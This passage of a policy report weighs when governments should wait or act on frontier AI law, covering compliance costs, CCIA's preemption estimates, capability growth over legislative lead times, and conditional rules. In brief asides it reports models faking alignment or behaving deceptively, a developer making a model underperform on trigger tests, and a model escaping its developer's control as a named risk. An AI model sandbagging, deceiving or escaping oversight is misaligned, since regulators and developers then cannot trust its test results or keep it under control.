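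Colorado's 2024 Act also didn't spread as SB 53 did. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. One difference is that Colorado's Act would have covered many employers, lenders and landlords, most of which had never written an AI risk assessment, whereas SB 53 covers a few developers that were already writing safety frameworks. The EU likewise postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment but kept the dates for general-purpose models. These two cases suggest that broad coverage caused more trouble than acting early, though they are too few to establish a rule.

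### What the rules cost

#### Compliance by one developer

There are few estimates of what a frontier law costs a single developer. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* complains that critics of state laws "don't even bother to estimate" the cost, but it also gives no estimate, calling the cost trivial for trillion-dollar companies.

In a hypothetical case, a developer needs 20 full-time staff, at $500,000 a year each, to write its framework, run the required assessments and report incidents. The total of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion. The smaller company would spend forty times as large a share of its revenue, which is a good argument for exempting small developers but not the largest ones.

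Besides adding paperwork, rules can cost developers revenue by delaying releases. Ball points out that companies recover much of a model's training cost within a few months, so a delay of even a few weeks could easily cost a leading developer far more than $10 million. Laws that require only disclosure mostly avoid this delay, because the company can prepare its documents while it tests the model.

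#### Later launches in Europe

One way to measure the downside of European rules is to compare launch dates. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch, and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

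These delays don't show how much the AI Act has slowed releases. They involved privacy and competition laws, and both products reached Europe before the Act's duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency also waited months for access to Mythos, but because of American restrictions rather than European rules. To estimate the delay the Act has caused, researchers would need cases where a company held back a model because of the Act's duties. They would also have to check the company's explanation, since a firm that opposes a law has a reason to blame it.

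#### CCIA's $600 billion

The largest figure in the American debate comes from CCIA, a trade group that, as CFO Dive notes, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates what the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws, but not what developers spend on compliance.

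About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. Its own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. It assumes that a single national rule would raise AI use by 20%, which gives a productivity gain of 3% (20% of 15%). It also assumes that contractors would pass on the whole gain in lower prices.

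The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from a projection by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035. That would add about $3.2 trillion to output over the decade, and the government would collect 17.3% of it.

CCIA credits this whole gain to preemption by comparing an economy with preemption and the full benefit of AI to one with neither. But Americans already use AI under existing state laws, and nobody expects them to stop. In its calculation for government contracts, CCIA assumes that preemption would increase AI use by only 20%. Applying the same assumption to the tax gain would reduce it from $561 billion to about $112 billion, and the total to about $151 billion. Both estimates still depend on the 20% figure, for which CCIA offers no evidence.

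The estimate is also unstable. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, put the gain at up to $269 billion. That report assumed a larger productivity gain for workers, so the savings on contracts were higher, at $65 billion. The tax gain was much lower, at $204 billion, because he counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year. In the later version the extra output builds up over time, which makes more sense if AI raises the growth rate. The total more than doubled because he changed his method and sources, without measuring the effect of any state law.

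CCIA's figures are even less informative about frontier rules. Its count of 131 state AI laws uses data updated on 10 July 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 that September and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, so the count includes neither law.

### What differing state laws cost

CCIA's argument that state laws can conflict is stronger than its attempts to quantify the damage. Matt Schruers, its chief executive, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that states could define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. Even a careful company may have to break one of those requirements to obey the other.

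The differences between frontier laws are less troublesome. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger. A developer that always meets the shorter deadline satisfies both. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, and doing one doesn't break any rule in California. In such cases, the developer pays roughly the cost of complying with the strictest law plus some duplicate filing, which is much less than the cost of three separate systems. The copied definitions also help, because the developer doesn't have to work out three times whether a model is covered.

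Federal delay is partly responsible for these drawbacks. If Congress had passed a national disclosure law in 2024, before any of the state frontier laws, it could have set one reporting deadline without overriding any state's rules. Now it has to override laws that people defend. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the FRONTIER Act would preempt, even though the bill takes many of its definitions from such laws.

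Trahan's proposed rewrite would let stricter state laws stand. This would remove some of the opposition, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, but it is harder to decide if, for example, one law requires more frequent audits and another gives its auditors more access.

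## When waiting was justified and when it was not

Congress made a national AI law harder to pass by waiting, because states have since adopted laws of their own and defend them. When it left gene splicing to the NIH in the 1970s, the delay did little harm. The economic models and the cases suggest five questions for telling such delays apart:

1. Is anyone gathering the information that the government is waiting for, and would it change the rule?
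2. How much irreversible harm could happen in the meantime?
3. How hard would the rule be to repeal?
4. Would the rule itself produce the missing information?
5. How long is the lead time?

Delay is easiest to defend when someone is doing the research, other rules limit the damage in the meantime, and lawmakers would struggle to undo a mistaken rule. There is more reason to adopt a rule soon if it would itself produce the information or would take years to become enforceable. The first question has two parts because a government can collect evidence for years without deciding how it would use it.

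### How far models can move during the lead time

METR measures how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On its original chart, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in two years. If the best models can complete one-hour tasks when lawmakers vote on a law, they could be completing 64-hour tasks, or more than a week and a half of full-time work, when the law becomes enforceable two years later.

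The table shows the same calculation for actual lead times. The two slower rates are AISI's estimates for cybersecurity tasks, from May 2026 (five months) and December 2025 (eight months).

| Time from adoption to enforcement | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (California) | 1.7 times as long | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 12 months (New York, roughly) | 8 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
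| 24 months (South Korea, at least) | 64 | 28 | 8 |
| 26 months (EU model rules) | 91 | 37 | 9.5 |

These multiples are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time were 10% longer, the factor of 64 would fall to about 44, and if it were 10% shorter, the factor would rise to about 100.

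Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The trend also mostly describes tasks whose results are easy to check. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

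Data from inside the companies suggest that models complete much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, models complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 20 months at METR's rate, but Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure is growing much more slowly than forecast.

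OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides another rough check. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could complete at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months. Even if it only doubled every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold in two years.

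The pace of improvement could also rise. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A government can also work backwards from the capability it is worried about. Suppose it wants enforceable duties in place before models can carry out cyberattacks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. If the length of attack that models can manage doubles every four months and the lead time is two years, it has to adopt the law when models can manage attacks of about 38 minutes. With a lead time of three months, it can wait until they can manage attacks of about 24 hours. A long lead time therefore makes lawmakers decide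 earlier, when they know less. Waiting may not give them a clear signal either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

### The cases compared

The verdicts in this table concern the decision to wait, given what officials could know at the time.

| Delay | Information gathered? | Irreversible harm meanwhile | Ease of repeal | Would the rule inform? | Lead time | Verdict |
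|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gene-splicing law, 1977–80 | Yes, and it led the NIH to relax its guidelines | Limited by conditions on grants, less so in companies | Hard | Little | – | Justified |
| US drug law, 1933–38 | No; companies had no duty to test | More than 100 deaths | Hard | Only if it required safety tests | – | Not justified |
| China's general AI law, since 2023 | Yes on content, little on dangerous capabilities | Low for content; unchecked for internal use | Harder than for ministry rules | Yes, if it covered development | About a month for the 2023 rules | Justified for content only |
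| EU high-risk duties, moved to 2027–28 | Yes; standards bodies were still working | Unfair decisions on jobs and credit | By amendment | Partly | More than three years | Justified, but lawmakers decided too late |
| EU model duties, companies' request for two more years | The Code came out a week later | Some | By amendment | Yes | 26 months | Right to refuse |
| South Korea's fines, suspended until 2027 or later | Companies and officials are working out the duties | Low while the law covers no model | Easy for the threshold | Yes, once it covers a model | At least two years | Justified for the first year |
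| California's frontier law, 2024–25 | Yes, by an expert group | Low, on the evidence of 2024 | Moderate | Yes | Three months | Narrowly justified |
| New York's start date, moved to 2027 | The state was setting up an office | Low; California's duties applied | Moderate | Yes | About a year | Justified |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | Auditors need a year of records | Low; other duties start in 2027 | Moderate | Yes | About a year and a half | Justified |
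| UK frontier bill, since 2024 | Yes, by AISI, but nobody has said what would change the decision | Rising | Moderate | Yes | Unknown | Justified for approval, not for disclosure |
| US federal statute, since 2025 | Partly, and mostly in secret | Rising, especially since Mythos | Hard | Yes | Unknown | Justified only as a stopgap |

New York and Illinois are easy to judge because they delayed for a specific purpose and set a date. California, the United Kingdom and the US federal government are harder.

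### California's year

SB 1047's first duties would have started in January 2025, and SB 53's started a year later. That wait was narrowly justified. Most of SB 1047's supporters agreed that the models of 2024 weren't yet dangerous, so a year's delay looked fairly safe. Newsom's experts used the time to collect evidence in public, and the state then adopted a law that took effect within about three months.

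The year also exposed faults in the way SB 1047 selected models. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that its $100 million cost threshold was soon outdated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They would instead regulate large developers as companies, for example those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. SB 53 added a revenue test but kept the compute threshold, so California only partly fixed these faults during the year.

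People who think Newsom should have signed SB 1047 can point to requirements that California lost with his veto and never got back. The bill would probably have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face break-in, and it would have started yearly audits in 2026. Legislators could have corrected its faults later, as EU lawmakers did when they amended their AI Act in less than eight months. None of Newsom's objections justified postponing the publication of safety plans.

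California could have had disclosure duties a year earlier, and the delay did some avoidable harm. The harm was probably small, since leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Ziosi reports that hypothetical risks became "serious, documented concerns" in the year after SB 53 passed, so the worst incidents came after the delay. Postponing the ban on dangerous releases was justified because the tests courts would have relied on were still immature.

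### Britain's wait

The best defence of Britain's decision to wait is that it has learned more in the meantime than many governments that passed laws. Caputo argues that expert staff help regulators see where a changing technology is going, and calls Britain's AISI a useful foundation. According to Winter and Bullock, AISI gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. It has tested models before release, while the EU, which has a statute, spent its first months of enforcement sending companies questions. Developers already publish safety plans for California and report incidents to Brussels, so a British statute might add little information. It also couldn't have made Washington share a model.

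All of this is a good case for AISI, but it doesn't explain why Britain has no reporting duty. Reports sent to the EU don't automatically reach the British government. A duty could also have applied to any company selling models in Britain, even in the weeks when AISI couldn't test that company's newest model.

British ministers have also not said what evidence would make them act. Transformer argued in 2024 that people who want evidence-based regulation should name that evidence.

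Britain still has good reason to delay requiring approval before release. Its reasons for delaying mandatory incident reporting became weak in September 2025 at the latest, when California enacted a law that Parliament could have adapted.

### Voluntary review in Washington

The case for relying on voluntary review is that federal statutes are hard to undo. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so a mistaken AI law could last for years. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a response to home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. The White House, by contrast, finished its review framework about two months after Trump's June order, and officials can revise it whenever they learn something. Companies also gave officials early access to powerful models, which no statute required.

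That is a fair defence of the review as an emergency measure in the summer of 2026. It is still a poor reason to go without a statute, because a legislature that passes few laws can't count on passing one quickly when it needs to. Tam notes that bipartisan bills for audits, incident reports and pre-release evaluations are already before Congress, but none has become law.

Voluntary access also yields less than it seems to, even when a company cooperates. Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

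The company's concern is reasonable, and a law can address it. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency rules, which require companies to publish information, from reporting rules, which require them to give it to a government agency in confidence. The Biden administration had proposed a reporting rule under its 2023 order. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months. The companies asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea.

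After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, the research institute where Winter and Bullock work, said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". He called for compulsory incident reporting and the power to investigate. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for compulsory reporting.

The federal government therefore acted in the wrong order. It improvised something close to pre-release approval, the kind of rule that most needs public criteria and reliable tests, without first adopting a low-burden reporting rule.

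### Options between acting and waiting

#### Disclosure first, with an expiry date

A disclosure rule is usually the safest first rule. Leicht adds that such rules can show lawmakers what kind of AI they are dealing with, which helps them write the next rule.

A sunset clause makes an early rule easier to drop, but lawmakers should count the period from the day the duties become enforceable. If a law with the EU's 26-month lead time expired three years after adoption, lawmakers would have only ten months of enforcement to judge it by.

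#### Conditional rules

Under a conditional rule, lawmakers vote now, but the duties start only when a stated event occurs. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help. Some companies have made such commitments voluntarily, and a regulator could enforce them.

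Leicht has two objections to a law whose duties start only when a condition is met. The first is that nobody can measure AI well enough to write a good condition. If an expert panel decides when the duties start, companies can't predict what the law will require. If a test score decides, a developer can train its model for the test or deliberately make it underperform. His second objection is that politicians get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years.

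Anthropic's own threshold shows how serious the measurement problem is. The company planned to strengthen its security and internal monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of research progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached that point. METR later estimated that AI had almost exactly doubled the pace of progress, but its range ran from well below the threshold to well above it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to a quote in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a law had used this trigger, the company and the regulator could have argued for months about whether it had been met, and the public couldn't have seen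 most of the evidence.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by choosing events that are easier to establish, such as a model breaking into another organisation's systems. They could also presume that a model is covered once a warning sign appears and let the developer prove otherwise, as the EU already does with its compute threshold. A company that withheld evidence would then weaken its own case. A latest start date would also help, because a company that manipulated a test could delay the rules only until that date. The European Commission's original plan for postponing the high-risk duties combined a condition with a latest date.

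Another way to handle vague conditions is to have a judge apply them, as Anthropic's draft federal bill would. According to Baker Botts, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Companies still couldn't be sure how a judge would rule, but they would know which dangers counted and would get a hearing.

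Leicht's political objection looks weaker given that American states have passed trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control, as the Financial Times' *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty* points out. Legislators therefore sometimes see a reward in passing a law that has no immediate effect. Voters already cared about those subjects, as many now care about AI. But a trigger such as a court ruling or a change in federal funding is much easier to recognise than a dangerous capability, so these laws don't answer his objection about measurement.

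Conditions can also turn out to be badly chosen. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists events that people in 2020 might have accepted as grounds for a pause, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developer's aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause now, but some of those conditions may instead have been poor signs of real danger. Since lawmakers can't know in advance which conditions are poor signs, the first trigger should probably start something reversible, such as extra testing or closer monitoring.

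#### Powers for an agency

Legislators can leave details such as the definition of a frontier model to an agency, which can usually change a rule faster than legislators can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock favour this, though they accept that agencies are less accountable to voters. They think the sponsors of SB 1047 wrote the $100 million threshold into the bill to reassure start-ups, which made the bill easier to support but harder to update.

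Unstable leadership can also make an agency unstable. A reader commenting on a shorter article by Bullock (2026) noted that the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which could make it harder to build an expert staff there. One compromise is to put minimum duties in the statute and let the agency add to them within limits. A new administration could then remove the additions but would need Congress to remove the minimum duties.

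#### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock propose what they call "radical optionality", in which governments avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on preparing to regulate. Governments would hire experts, fund outside testers, set security standards for developers and build secure ways to share information. This takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is plain will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock would accept almost any cost to taxpayers, because they think even a 5% chance of improving how such an important technology arrives would justify the money.

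Their proposal includes several binding rules, even though it sounds like an argument for waiting. They want reporting and transparency duties first, then independent audits, together with whistleblower protection. A government that builds an expert institute but adopts none of these rules has followed only part of their advice.

Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They want elected bodies to supervise the agencies, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposal, citing the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic as an example of apparent abuse. Their argument about money is less convincing, because governments compete with AI companies for a small number of experts, so hiring more people for one task can leave another undone.

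Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out a larger problem, which is deciding when to stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock mention conditional rules as one way to keep regulation flexible, and such rules could also help with this decision. Lawmakers could fund an institute and, in the same law, specify which events would trigger stricter duties or at least a vote on them. Britain has an institute but has not committed to act on specific events in this way.

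### Different dates for different rules

A government can adopt a disclosure rule before anyone agrees on how to measure danger, because companies mostly report what they already know. Lawmakers can also drop the rule without dismantling a large agency. The right time to adopt one is when a few developers start building models that might become dangerous within several years. For the United States and Europe, that was probably 2024 or 2025.

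A duty to test can follow soon afterwards if lawmakers state it in general terms and give outside testers access. Yearly audits can start about a year after the first duties, as in Illinois.

Pre-release approval needs much more, because officials have to be able to trust a good test result, and they can't yet. A wrong refusal could cost a developer much of what its model would have earned, while a wrong approval could give customers false confidence. These are good reasons to delay requiring approval, but they would be much weaker if a single release could do damage that society couldn't recover from. A power to ask a court to halt a model can come earlier, because it costs developers little until the government uses it.

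The objections to approval are not reasons to delay disclosure, but legislators often put both requirements in one bill. Newsom couldn't sign SB 1047's safety plans into law without its bar on dangerous releases, so his objections to the bill's design also delayed disclosure in California by a year. Legislators can avoid this by passing the lighter duties separately. They would still have to begin work on approval early, because the tests, staff and secure facilities it needs could take longer to put in place than the law takes to pass.
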